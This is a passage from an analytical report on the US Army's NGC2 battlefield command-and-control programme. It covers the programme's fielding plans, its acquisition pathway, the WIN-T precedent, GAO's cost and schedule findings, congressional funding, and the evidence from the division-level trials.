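C2 Fix also makes NGC2 less urgent for the units that received it, because it gave them smaller, more mobile command posts, though not the common data baseline. But it reached only three full divisions, far fewer than the Army hopes to equip with NGC2.

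### Why a corps headquarters comes next

The Army's stated reason for moving up to a corps is largely practical. Joe Welch, who runs its command-and-control portfolio, said in July that the data and application layers are "more straightforward to provide" at higher levels than radios and field computers are at lower ones. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* reported his remarks at the end of PC-C6. A headquarters has relatively few sites to equip, whereas a division needs devices for its vehicles and thousands of soldiers.

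I Corps is therefore getting software first and is to receive all four layers eventually. III Armored Corps is instead receiving transport and infrastructure equipment now, which an Army official told Lawrence would let it adopt the data and application layers when they arrive.

Starting with a headquarters is sensible because delivery is easier there, but a headquarters won't necessarily gain the most. Much of what a corps commander needs to know comes from lower units. Until those units have NGC2, their reports will have to pass through converters from legacy systems or be typed in by hand. A headquarters could still benefit from having its own intelligence, supply and artillery planning in one place.

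I Corps also has a connection to the war in Ukraine, which prompted much of this effort. It works with Security Assistance Group-Ukraine, the US-led command in Germany that supports Ukraine's forces, and uses what it learns to prepare for other conflicts (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

Funding may delay NGC2 more than software does. The Army aims to field the system across I Corps by the end of fiscal year 2027, but the corps's commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, said on 13 October that the pace depended on resources. The Army has requested $904 million for NGC2 research, development and scaling in fiscal year 2027, according to Ceder, while DefenseScoop put the amount at stake at nearly $4 billion. The larger figure probably includes radios and computers, as the $3.3 billion request for 2026 did. If Congress provides the rest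 of the money late, signing the contract early will save little time.

### The software acquisition pathway

The Pentagon has six sets of rules, called pathways, for buying different kinds of equipment and services. The software acquisition pathway, which has its own section of federal law, lets a programme deliver software in repeated small releases. GAO describes a planning phase, in which the programme writes a strategy with a roadmap and a release schedule, and an execution phase, in which small teams of users, developers, testers and cybersecurity specialists build the software and keep revising it.

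The first version for use in the field is the "minimum viable capability release", an initial set of features useful enough to be worth having. Suppose an artillery application first shows only targets and guns. If crews find that they also need shell counts, the developers can add them in the next release. Under the older approach, somebody had to think of shell counts when writing the requirements. Mingus and his co-authors complain that those requirements could run to a thousand pages and were out of date by the time the Army approved them. For NGC2 the Army wrote a much shorter "characteristics of need" document and updated it twice between May 2024 and GAO's audit.

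NGC2 entered the planning phase of its acquisition pathway in September 2024, and the Army expected to begin the execution phase before the end of fiscal year 2026. The pathway covers the data, application and infrastructure layers, while the Army buys radios and other hardware under different rules.

In March 2025 the secretary of defense made the software acquisition pathway the preferred one for all software development in weapon systems, so NGC2 is not receiving a special exemption. Programmes on the pathway typically still need a cost estimate before execution and have to update it every year, although an estimate for the software would leave out much of NGC2.

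### The precedent of WIN-T

The Army has promised Congress a modern battlefield network before. It planned the Warfighter Information Network-Tactical (WIN-T) in three increments to carry voice, data and video between units. The Army fielded Increment 1, a stationary network, between 2004 and 2012. Increment 2 put communications into moving vehicles, and the Army expected it to cost $20 billion over its lifetime. Increment 3 was to extend the mobile network to every commander down to company level, but the Army cut it back in fiscal year 2014 because of its cost.

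By 2017 the Army had spent more than $6 billion on WIN-T. It requested over $400 million more that spring, but in September it asked Congress to let it move $554 million out of existing network programmes. According to Breaking Defense, it proposed to halt a vehicle radio and a headquarters system called Command Post of the Future immediately, and to stop buying WIN-T Increment 2 after fiscal year 2018. The Department of Defense's report on the programme, *WIN-T Inc 2 December 2017 SAR* (2018), confirms that the 2018 purchase was to be the last.

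The Pentagon's operational testers had concluded in fiscal year 2015 that WIN-T Increment 2 would not survive against an adversary because of its cybersecurity weaknesses. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, called WIN-T fragile and vulnerable and doubted that it would work in the kind of war he expected. Michael Turner, who chaired the House subcommittee, asked Crawford to grade the Army's performance. Crawford gave it a C, and Turner replied that many members would give it a lower grade.

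The Army got some use from the $6 billion. Mingus, who testified beside Crawford, said Increment 1 had given the whole Army a basic capability, according to Defense Daily. Some of the equipment also lasted a long time, and III Armored Corps was still handing in WIN-T gear in September 2026.

Army leaders say they now work differently. They tried NGC2 with whole divisions before extending it, they use commercial technology where they can, and they expect to replace companies whose products stop being useful. More than 60 companies contribute to NGC2. LaNeve said in July that the Army would drop any product that did not perform as advertised, though officials did not name any.

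The Army proposed much of this in 2017, when its witnesses told the House Armed Services Committee that they would use rapid prototyping and other transaction agreements, and put developers alongside the soldiers who used their products. But they had no replacement for WIN-T. Turner objected that they had described a process rather than a system, and Crawford conceded that they had no final system in mind. The Army now has a real answer to the charge that it is repeating itself, because a division has used its new system in the field, and the Army reached that point with the methods it described in 2017.

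WIN-T is still an awkward precedent for the claim that software improves through use. By March 2017 the Army had fielded Increment 2 to 14 brigades and seven division headquarters, though GAO rated its defences against cyberattack as high risk that year. Field use revealed faults, as advocates of early fielding would expect, but the Army was slow to act on them. Crawford admitted that the Army had first tried to solve the problems with more training, until an outside study and its own commanders made clear that training would not be enough.

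Smaller commitments are the best protection against a repeat of WIN-T. If the data layer performs poorly in I Corps, the Army can let Anduril's options lapse. The hardware is a much larger commitment. The Army's NGC2 request for fiscal year 2026 alone, mostly for hardware, was more than half of what it had spent on WIN-T by 2017, before adjusting for inflation.

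## The case for a cost estimate and schedule first

When the Army signed Anduril's contract, it had not published an estimate of what NGC2 would cost over its life, or a list of the units that would receive it after fiscal year 2027. GAO had recommended both six weeks earlier, without asking the Army to stop fielding NGC2 in the meantime. GAO objected that the Army can't tell whether it has the time and money to meet its tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

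### How GAO judged the programme

Senators asked for the audit in a 2024 report that accompanied the annual defence policy bill. From January 2025 to August 2026, GAO's staff read the Army's requirements, budget requests, test results and contract information, and interviewed responsible officials. They did not run trials or produce their own cost estimate. The audit is therefore good evidence about what the Army had and had not worked out, but weak evidence about whether NGC2 will be late or too expensive.

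GAO compared the Army's work with how leading companies develop products, which it had studied in an earlier report. These companies write a business case, the information that justifies developing a product, and revise it as they learn more. GAO calls this an "iterative business case" and divides it into four elements.

- **Market and user needs:** the problem the product should solve, and for whom.
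- **Product definition:** what the product will do, in more detail as work goes on.
- **Target schedule:** the best estimate of when a first useful version will arrive, and how much slack there is.
- **Internal value:** the costs and benefits, including what the company gives up by not developing something else.

The Army did well on the first two elements but had gaps in the other two, schedule and cost. It collected soldiers' comments at its exercises and changed the equipment in response. It also kept its requirements loose enough to revise. Its call for proposals is staying open for two years, so companies can keep offering products for any of the four layers after the first awards. GAO thought these methods could help the Army respond to new technology and to companies that perform badly, if the Army carries them out as intended.

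Company practice is a fairly lenient standard for a programme like NGC2, because it accepts early estimates that later turn out wrong. One could object that a company can drop an unprofitable product and choose its own launch date, while the Army needs some way of commanding its divisions whatever it costs, and an enemy might determine when. But the Pentagon's own acquisition strategy of November 2025, which made speed its organising principle, also called for early and accurate cost estimates.

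### What the $3.3 billion covers

The NGC2 costs of about $3.3 billion in GAO's summary are the request for fiscal year 2026 alone, though the summary's phrase "through fiscal year 2026" makes the figure easy to misread as the total so far. GAO's breakdown by layer covers only that year, and MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, also read the figure as a single year's request. The request was about $1.2 billion more than the same budget lines had in 2025, so the two years together come to more than $5 billion.

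NGC2 is a collection of programmes funded through many budget lines, so the total depends on which lines one counts. Army officials told DefenseScoop the same 2026 request was around $3 billion, while MeriTalk's *Army Slated to Spend $2.9B on NGC2 in FY 2026* put it at $2.9 billion.

The Army requested $3.78 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to The Washington Times (2026). That was 14% more than GAO's count of the 2026 request. Other outlets round the 2027 figure to nearly $4 billion.

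The 2027 total also pays for more than new systems in divisions. Munoz reported in *Pentagon budget 2027* that it includes C2NOW, a programme that replaces the WIN-T network. Some accounts give a much smaller figure of $904 million, which is probably the research and development part, since it comes up in Defense News' article on that funding, *Here's what's behind the US Army's $2.1B R&D funding increase*.

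### A rough range for the whole effort

Army officials told GAO that the full technology stack for the 4th Infantry Division cost over $1 billion, including hardware, software and licences. Equipping eleven divisions at that price would cost over $11 billion, not counting any corps headquarters.

A second rough method starts from the annual budget. If the Army received $3.78 billion in each of the six fiscal years from 2027 to 2032, the total would be about $22.7 billion. Adding the 2026 request brings it to about $26 billion.

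Neither figure is a forecast. The first leaves out the corps and the replacement of old equipment in the rest of the Army. It also assumes that every division costs the same, but officials expect an armoured division to cost more than an airborne one. The second assumes a flat budget for six years, although the replacement of old equipment should end in fiscal year 2029. Both leave out the cost of running the system after 2032. The higher figure is more than twice the lower one, and an outsider cannot narrow that range much using the published numbers.

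According to a GAO footnote, an Army budget group reviewed the service's spending plans and identified over $11 billion in future years that could move to NGC2. Presumably the Army had meant to spend that money on something else. The fourth element of GAO's business case applies here because, without a total cost for NGC2, Army leaders and Congress can't compare it with what they would be giving up.

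### Two or three divisions a year

The Army aims to equip two to three divisions a year and all 11 within its five-year budget plan, according to *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort* (Edwards, 2026). The plan that accompanies the 2027 budget ends with fiscal year 2031, a year before the date officials gave GAO.

Times in the table below run from 1 October 2026, the start of fiscal year 2027. The years in brackets are the fiscal years in which the work would finish.

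| Units still to equip | At two a year | At three a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 divisions | 5.5 years (2032) | 3.7 years (2030) |
| Nine divisions, if both test divisions count as done | 4.5 years (2031) | 3 years (2029) |
| Ten divisions, if only the 4th counts as done | 5 years (2031) | 3.3 years (2030) |
| Ten divisions and four corps | 7 years (2033) | 4.7 years (2031) |

The Army still has to return to the 25th, so only one of the two test divisions counts as done. That leaves ten divisions, which at two a year would take all five years of the plan, with no slack for a late delivery or a division that deploys at the wrong moment.

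The four corps come on top. When officials described NGC2's likely yearly cost to GAO, they assumed the fielding of two units a year and counted a corps as a unit. At that rate the Army would finish a year after its 2032 goal. To meet the goal it needs an average of about 2.3 units a year, and to finish within the five-year plan it needs 2.8. (This overstates the work somewhat, because a corps headquarters needs far less equipment than a division.)

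The goal is achievable on paper, at a pace within the range the Army has given. The first-year plan is slightly faster, with I Corps, the 7th Infantry Division and the rest of the 25th's equipment all due in fiscal year 2027.

Soldiers' time may be a tighter limit than equipment. The 4th Infantry Division had about a year between the prototype agreement and PC-C6, and company engineers worked alongside its soldiers for much of it. Welch said in August that later units would probably have less time up front, because the Army couldn't ask them to stop focusing on readiness in order to train on new equipment. DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans* reported that he was confident the Army could manage this, but with "a different viewpoint on the whole thing". The first units to go through the shorter process will show whether three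 a year is realistic.

### The department's reply

The Pentagon accepted both recommendations, then asked GAO to change its findings. Martin Zybura, an Army acquisition official, signed the reply on 1 July, and GAO printed it with the final audit.

The department said the Army no longer had only short-term plans and that its schedule now ran to fiscal year 2032, "assuming NGC2 remains fully resourced". The schedule listed the active Army, National Guard and Reserve units that would receive new transport and infrastructure equipment over 30 months. For the full system, it gave the number of "division equivalents" the Army would equip each year. The Army names the specific units two years ahead.

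This answers part of the criticism. A yearly count is enough to check whether the plan adds up to 11 divisions and four corps, but not to work out what each year will cost, because an armoured division and an airborne division need different equipment. The Army has a reasonable excuse for not naming the divisions it will equip in 2031, since it can't know which ones will be deployed then. GAO allows for this by asking the Army to reassess the schedule as NGC2 develops. A provisional list that the Army revised each year would meet the recommendation.

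The department said it had identified NGC2's costs through fiscal year 2032 and included them in the 2027 budget submission, though the Army's cost and economics office was still validating the estimate. This is real progress since May, when GAO found that the Army had no initial estimate for the life of the whole effort. But the Army hopes to finish handing out the equipment in 2032, and a life-cycle estimate would also have to cover repairs, licences and replacements in the years after that.

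As further evidence on cost, the department listed five Ivy Sting exercises, four Lightning Surge exercises (the 25th Infantry Division's equivalent) and PC-C6, which had not yet taken place when Zybura signed the letter. Exercises don't replace a cost estimate, though they can improve one by showing how many radios a battalion needs or how often computers break.

GAO kept both findings in the final version. It still listed the two recommendations as open on 10 September, which means little by itself. Only three weeks had passed, and GAO changes the status only after confirming what an agency has done. The Army does not appear to have published a validated estimate since then.

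### Costing something that keeps changing

The most serious argument against a life-cycle estimate is that nobody can know what NGC2 will be in ten years. The Army expects to replace applications, add sensors and drop companies whose products disappoint, so a 2026 estimate of the system's software costs in 2036 is bound to be wrong.

But most of the money is for things the Army can count, such as radios, antennas and computers with known prices. To estimate their cost, the Army needs to know how many of each item a unit gets, how many units there are, and how often the items wear out. The cost of software licences is harder to predict, but the Army has already paid for a year or more of them in two divisions.

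GAO's proposal allows for the uncertainty. GAO wants the Army to provide preliminary costs with its budget request for fiscal year 2028 and update them regularly, and suggests that the Army could give a range. If the Army estimated, for example, that a division would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.5 billion, ten divisions would cost between $8 billion and $15 billion. Even with a range that wide, Congress could see whether the top of it was affordable, and a later estimate of $20 billion would be a clear warning.

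The Army told GAO it would begin long-term estimates after NGC2's planning phase, so that it could draw on the trials in the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions. Waiting made sense in 2025, when the Army had equipped neither division, but it makes less sense after 29 July 2026, when the Army announced that it was ready to extend NGC2 across the force. If the Army had enough information to make that decision, it could also have given a range of costs.

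When the first estimate is due, the Army will still lack some of its "basis of issue plans", which list how much of each item a unit receives. It wrote an early one for the 4th Infantry Division, but doesn't expect baseline plans for transport and infrastructure until October 2027, when fiscal year 2028 starts. The 2028 budget request should come out months before that. The first estimate will therefore rest partly on one division's equipment list, which is another reason to give a range.

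The software acquisition pathway requires a cost estimate, but that estimate will cover only part of NGC2. The three layers on the pathway made up only 47% of the 2026 request, and some of the infrastructure hardware follows other rules. Officials told GAO that the other programmes within NGC2 would have their own estimates. Adding those up would be a start, though someone would have to check that they are based on the same number of divisions in the same years.

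### What Congress has decided

Congress had asked for some of this information before GAO published its audit. The fiscal 2026 defence policy law, signed on 18 December 2025, withheld half of NGC2's funding for the year until the secretary of the Army reported on procurement, testing, integration and fielding plans, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. If the programme received about $3 billion, the amount withheld was roughly $1.5 billion.

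The House version, in Garbarino's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), called for detailed funding plans and an assessment of the cost and capability of current and proposed equipment, but not a life-cycle estimate. The final law added a requirement for plans to complete a formal operational test before the Army fields new equipment for anything other than experiments (LegisLetter, *S. 1071*, 2025). That requirement bears directly on I Corps.

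Under the law, the Army can release the withheld money by submitting plans. The Washington Times (2025) described a stricter measure, one that held back money until there was sufficient proof that NGC2 worked. It is unclear from public accounts whether the Army has submitted its report.

Congress has also been cautious about letting the Army move money around. In the 2026 spending bill, appropriators allowed more than a dozen of the budget-line mergers the Army had asked for but refused its wider request for flexible funding, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Don't Grant Army's Full Agile Funding Push, 'Discourage' Future Requests*. For 2027 the Army merged about half the lines in its command-and-control budget, Defense Daily's *Army Details Request For Budget Line Consolidation In FY '27* reported. Larger lines help a programme that changes often, because managers can shift money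 from a poor radio to a better one without asking Congress. But they also make it harder for Congress to see what each layer costs, which adds to the need for a separate estimate.

Congress has not yet decided how much NGC2 will get for fiscal year 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved its defence bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). By 11 August, three of the four House and Senate committees that handle the defence budget had marked up the request (McDougall, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, 2026). The fourth was probably the Senate Appropriations Committee, whose draft is dated 15 November (*Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026).

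Heckman's *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* (2026) reported that the government is meanwhile running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. In late November lawmakers still had to choose between passing full-year bills and extending the stopgap. The White House was seeking exemptions from the next stopgap for the Golden Dome missile-defence project and a new battleship, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Its summary does not mention an exemption for NGC2.

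A stopgap generally keeps programmes at the previous year's level of spending and bars them from starting new work or increasing production. If one lasted all year, and NGC2's 2026 funding was about the $3 billion that officials had described, the programme would fall roughly $780 million short of its 2027 request. That is about three-quarters of the cost of the 4th Infantry Division's equipment. The Army has said the 2027 money would pay for the full system in two divisions, so it might have to put off equipping most of one of them. A year-long stopgap is plausible, since the military spent all of fiscal year 2025 under one for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

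Completing only one unit in 2027 would use up most of the slack in the schedule. The Army would have 13 left for the following five years, or 2.6 a year, to meet the 2032 goal. The department's condition that NGC2 remain fully resourced would already have failed in the first year. A cost estimate would show which units the Army could postpone most cheaply, though it would not make Congress pass a budget on time.

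### Whether the Army can wait for the estimate

The Army can probably get a cost estimate before committing to more of the data layer, because Anduril's work beyond I Corps depends on options. The president's budget normally reaches Congress in February, although the Army's 2027 request did not appear until late April 2026. Even with a similar delay, the estimate GAO wants would arrive about seven months after the award. If the base period lasts a year or more, the Army could have the figures before it had to order the next large piece of work. However, the published terms do not require it to wait for them before exercising an option.

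The data layer accounted for only 4% of the 2026 request, and the Army is buying most of the rest on a faster timetable. Persistent Systems won an $87.5 million order for NGC2 radios in February 2026, which brought its total to $121.5 million. The 30-month replacement of older servers and network equipment was due to begin at the end of fiscal year 2026, so it would be nearly a quarter of the way through by late April 2027.

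## Whether the trials show the system is ready for a corps

The Army's main evidence for buying on that timetable comes from trials it held between March 2025 and July 2026, which grew from one battalion to a whole division fighting a live opponent. The published accounts describe no trial in which a corps headquarters commanded several divisions through NGC2, so the Army is partly betting that the system will work for I Corps.

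Most of these accounts come from the Army, Anduril and Lockheed Martin, which all have a stake in the programme. The main exceptions are GAO's summary of one Army evaluation and press reporting from Fort Irwin.

### From one battalion to a networked brigade

Soldiers first tried NGC2 in the field in March 2025, at Project Convergence Capstone 5, the predecessor of PC-C6. Heininger (2025), in *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence*, described a soldier-led "proof of principle" that would let the Army assess its progress. A proof of principle only has to show that an approach can work at all. But commanders and soldiers did use the equipment in realistic missions, according to the U.S. Army's *'Really opened our eyes'*.

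The 4th Infantry Division then began the Ivy Sting exercises in Colorado. The U.S. Army's *‘It’s about lethal formations’* explains that the division would add hardware and software piece by piece, and would fight at PC-C6 with NGC2 instead of its legacy systems. GAO's audit describes a plan for eight Ivy Stings, one a month from August 2025 to March 2026, but the division held five numbered ones.

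Ivy Sting 1, in September 2025, was a narrow trial that linked single sensors to single decisions or weapons. Soldiers fired M777 towed howitzers. Lattice and Palantir's Target Workbench program handled the targeting from headquarters down to the guns, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*.

At Ivy Sting 2 that autumn, the division tried AI on a live target. Recognition software picked out a tank, a Striveworks application called Sky Saber marked it as hostile, and soldiers then reviewed the information and decided to fire. ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025) reported that the same AI models compared pictures from before and after the strike to check for a hit. This is the clearest public example of what Striveworks does in NGC2. It also shows that software can label a target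 hostile before any soldier has looked at it. Using the same models to identify targets and check for hits is risky because a model that mistakes a decoy for a tank may then report that a tank was destroyed.

The division also connected its Q-53 radar, which tracks incoming shells back to the gun that fired them. Its data had previously passed through several legacy systems, according to COTS Journal. (Anduril's later summary of the series has nothing specific on Ivy Sting 3.)

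Ivy Sting 4 took more than two weeks in January and February 2026. The division went from one networked artillery system to six, and tested logistics, the tracking of soldiers' vital signs and ways of overcoming jammers, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026) reported that the division also used Marine Corps data to fire a howitzer at a target the Marines had provided. Anduril counted more than 50 uses of the system there, all in "structured training lanes". A lane is a prepared course for practising a set task, so a crew has a fair idea of what is coming.

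The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which tests equipment independently of the offices that buy it, wrote detailed reports on several of the trials. The one that GAO summarises covers an Ivy Sting held in January and February 2026, which must be the fourth. The evaluators found that the computers could support the software and that the Army had integrated data with other services and foreign partners.

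They judged the radios and satellite links resilient but not fully stressed, and Anduril's figures help explain why. The company says that Ivy Sting 5, in March, tripled the network to more than 65 edge computers, so Ivy Sting 4 probably had about 22. A network of that size puts little strain on a division's radios.

Ivy Sting 5 had more than 20 applications and 25 data feeds. Anduril says targeting times fell "from hours to minutes" when special operations troops passed a target to a Marine rocket launcher, but it doesn't give either time.

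### Ivy Mass

In April and May 2026, the entire 4th Infantry Division used the network for the first time, in an exercise called Ivy Mass, according to MilitaryLeak's *How Team Anduril and US Army Took Lattice* (2026). The exercise used 160 edge computers, about seven times as many as Ivy Sting 4 three months earlier. But there were only 2,500 devices, one for every four to eight soldiers in a typical division, so most soldiers probably didn't carry one.

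In Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Scaling Up NGC2 Work At Division-Level Ivy Mass Exercise*, Zach Kramer of Anduril said this scale was needed to prove that NGC2 was "an Army-wide solution". He has a point, because some faults appear only when thousands of devices compete for the same radio channels, and a trial with 22 computers would miss them.

The U.S. Army says that the division fought through cyber and electromagnetic attacks modelled on real threats, but it doesn't say how many there were or which ones got through. The division also rehearsed for at least one exercise with poor communications, according to a photo caption in Defense Daily. That rehearsal makes the exercise weaker evidence of how a staff would cope with unexpected jamming.

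Company engineers worked alongside soldiers during Ivy Mass. In the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, Major Emerson Davis, an operations officer in the division, praised this arrangement because soldiers could work out solutions with industry teams and get changes sooner. It was a good way to improve a prototype, but it meant that Ivy Mass couldn't show how well soldiers would manage without their help.

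### The trials in Hawaii and the Philippines

At Lightning Surge 2 in February 2026, soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division used Lockheed Martin's version of the system to fire howitzers and HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. They combined electronic-warfare data, drone video and damage reports in their digital artillery systems, according to Lockheed Martin (2026).

Lightning Surge 3, held in May, is the trial most like the job I Corps faces. It was part of Balikatan, the annual US-Philippine exercise, and the division ran it from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines at once. Hawaii and the Philippines are about 5,300 miles apart. The Army says the trial brought sensors, artillery and airspace management together in one real-time view, but it gives no figures for delays or lost messages.

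Breaking Defense reported in June that the 25th used a different data layer design, which limits how much its experience applies to I Corps. That design was built on software from Raft, which also contributes to the common data baseline, so some of the experience should carry over. Success at Balikatan is decent evidence that the Army can move data across the Pacific through one platform, but much weaker evidence about Lattice, whose nodes have to keep copies of the same records synchronized over those distances.

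### Ten days in the Mojave

PC-C6 was the hardest trial. Ellis told reporters that his division had expected to fight for nine days without a break (Axios, *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). The 4th Infantry Division sent more than 8,500 soldiers. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) gives a total of about 10,000 participants, including allied forces and companies, which fits that number better than other reports of 10,000 soldiers do. The participants tested more than 90 technologies.

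The opponent was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which is based at Fort Irwin and plays the enemy for visiting units. It was free to choose its own moves, and soldiers said it used jammers. The division kept vendors out of the training area, so soldiers had to fight without contractor support. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) described these conditions after its reporter spent four days there. The conditions make PC-C6 much better evidence than a rehearsed exercise with engineers standing by.

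The common map did best in the trials. Ellis said that what "really worked" was being able to see where his soldiers were and where the division believed the enemy was, which let the division fire and move faster. Soldiers in lower units told DefenseScoop much the same about real-time location tracking, and found some of the AI-backed applications useful. The map probably works, since the general and the soldiers under him praised it independently.

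Those soldiers also described fairly frequent connection problems and hardware that overheated. According to Ellis, soldiers got antennas working again by cooling them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Some applications didn't show all the data the soldiers needed.

The heat may be the easiest of these problems to fix, with better cooling or different equipment. Missing data is more troubling because it concerns the data layer's main purpose. The cause isn't clear from the public accounts. It might be an application's display, a converter or an unconnected source.

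No public figure shows how often the connection problems happen, so their importance is hard to judge. Suppose a mission needs a drone, a radio link, an edge computer and a gun crew's device, and each works 95% of the time. If they fail independently, all four work 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If each works 99% of the time, all four work 96% of the time. A mesh network with spare routes would be more reliable. Heat could make the system less reliable, since it affects all the equipment in one place at the same time.

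### The drones that soldiers couldn't find on the network

The soldiers whom DefenseScoop interviewed about drones at PC-C6 said either that their drones weren't connected to NGC2 or that they didn't know. Anduril told the publication that its Bolt-M, a drone that can carry an explosive charge, was connected.

Both accounts could be true, since a drone might pass data to the network through its ground equipment without the operator noticing. But an operator who doesn't know whether the artillery can see his target will call it in by radio anyway, leaving the connection unused. The gap is surprising because the Army had made integration with NGC2 a key consideration in choosing technologies for the experiment. In the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, David Meyer, an Army official, said the first question about a new sensor is now "does it talk to NGC2?"

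The drones were useful. After one platoon had lost two of its armoured vehicles, its soldiers hid and used a drone to destroy enemy vehicles as they passed. But that success isn't evidence that NGC2 works if the drone was working independently of it. The Bolt-M's overheating isn't necessarily a fault in NGC2 either. Soldiers often flew drones well short of their advertised range, partly because they shared the airspace with the rest of the division and had to wait for a slot. A shared picture of the airspace might help with that, if drone crews could use it.

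One soldier reported a 30-second delay when using Teledyne's Rogue 1 drone. The company called the report "suspect". If the video lagged that much, a truck going 30 kilometres an hour would be 250 metres from where it appeared on the screen. Teledyne had no engineers in the training area, so it couldn't readily tell whether the drone was faulty or its operator had made a mistake.

DefenseScoop's drone article is based on interviews with more than half a dozen soldiers, out of more than 8,500. It is good evidence that these problems occurred, but not of how common they were.

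### Ellis's verdict and the missing evaluation

Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" and, in a separate interview, "ready, but not done". He commands the division that built the prototype and said he was proud of it, so he isn't a neutral judge, but few people have seen more of the system in use.

His verdict seems fair for the common map and location tracking, but it is generous to an application that leaves out data its users need, because that is a missing function. He was also talking about a division, not a corps. According to the Army, the 4th Infantry Division will spend the next year refining how it fights with NGC2. I Corps will receive the system over much the same period.

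The Army declared NGC2 ready to scale on the day PC-C6 ended, before independent evaluators had finished assessing the exercise, which was the only division-scale trial against a live opponent. The Army's test command was still working on the results in August and had nothing to share about what they showed of NGC2's strengths and limits. It doesn't appear to have published the results since. Army leaders did have evaluations of earlier exercises when they made the announcement, and they may have seen early findings from PC-C6.

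That evaluation should be better than a general's impressions or a reporter's interviews, because the command's evaluators compare soldiers' comments with digital records from the equipment. If a soldier complains that an application keeps failing, the evaluators can check its logs for the cause.

A spokesperson for the command said that vendors were fixing software problems between events, and that soldiers had "more capable and refined systems with every exercise". That improvement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the system is ready. Judging readiness requires a standard, such as the share of messages that must arrive within ten seconds, and the Army has not published one for PC-C6. The formal operational test that Congress wants planned before wider fielding would normally include such a standard.

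### The claim that artillery missions take 90% less time

*Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract* (McMiler, 2026) reports Anduril's claim that NGC2 cut the time required for artillery fires during Ivy Mass by 90% compared with legacy systems. The article doesn't specify how many missions were timed, who timed them or which steps the timing covered. It describes the baseline only as "legacy systems".

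The choice of baseline could greatly change the measured time saving. Defence Industry Europe's article on Ivy Sting 1 compares NGC2 with soldiers who work out firing data by hand, using charts and protractors, but the Army has had computers for this work for decades. If a mission took two minutes with NGC2, the saving would be 90% compared with 20 minutes by hand, but 67% compared with six minutes on an older computer.

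An average from a small number of missions could also mislead. If four missions on legacy systems took 5, 5, 5 and 65 minutes, the last because a radio failed, their average would be 20 minutes, and a two-minute mission on NGC2 would again look 90% faster. It would be 60% faster than a typical legacy mission of five minutes.

McMiler attributes the figure to Anduril alone. The Army's July announcement says NGC2 shortens the "digital kill chain", the electronic steps from finding a target to attacking it, but gives no percentage. GAO's summary of the test command's report gives no mission times. The test command collects digital records from the systems it evaluates, so it may well be able to check the claim.

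The biggest uncertainty is which step Anduril timed. The table shows a hypothetical mission that takes 20 minutes on legacy systems. With NGC2, only data transfer is 90% faster in the middle column, while every step is 90% faster in the last column.

| Step | Legacy systems (minutes) | Only data transfer 90% faster | Every step 90% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and identify the target | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
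| Pass on and retype the data | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Check and approve the attack | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Aim and load the gun | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Shell in flight | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **14.6** | **2** |

A 90% cut in a step that takes 30% of the mission's time shortens the whole mission by 27%, because the saving equals the step's share of the total time multiplied by the cut in that step. The scenario in the last column is impossible, because software can't make a shell fly ten times faster. It would also leave the officer 24 seconds to approve the attack.

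The number of missions an hour would rise even less. If a separate team handles each step, the slowest step limits the rate. On the legacy systems that step is retyping, which takes six minutes and allows ten missions an hour. With NGC2 it would be finding targets, which takes five minutes and allows twelve.

Some missions could save far more. When one service hands a target to another, most of the time may go on waiting and retyping. If that took 170 minutes of a three-hour mission, cutting it by 90% would shorten the mission to 27 minutes, a saving of 85%. Anduril's "hours to minutes" at Ivy Sting 5 may describe a case like this. So the 90% figure isn't absurd, and NGC2 probably does save artillery crews a useful amount of time. But in its current form, the figure shouldn't count for much in a decision about I Corps. It also covers only speed, not whether the shells hit the right target.

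### What carries over to the Pacific

Anduril calls I Corps "a significantly harder operational problem" than the division trials, Lawrence reported. Part of the difficulty is size. III Armored Corps, with four divisions like I Corps, has nearly 90,000 soldiers, according to Task & Purpose's *III Armored Corps moves to Western Hemisphere Command*. That is about ten times as many as the 4th Infantry Division took to PC-C6. I Corps may be smaller, but equipping each of its divisions as fully as the 4th was at Ivy Mass would still take 640 edge computers and 10,000 devices.

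Traffic can grow faster than the number of devices. If every device received every other device's reports, four times as many devices would mean sixteen times as many deliveries. A corps will therefore have to filter out a much larger share of reports than a division does, and someone will have to decide which ones its headquarters doesn't need to see.

When a satellite link failed in the Mojave, one radio could often pass messages to the next, but radios on two islands a thousand miles apart have no such chain between them. High-frequency radio can reach that far by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, but it is slow. At 9.6 kilobits a second, a common speed for older sets, a link carries three 400-byte records a second. Sending one report from each of 10,000 devices would take about 55 minutes, and by then the first would be long out of date. Newer sets are much faster, but still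 much slower than a good satellite link.

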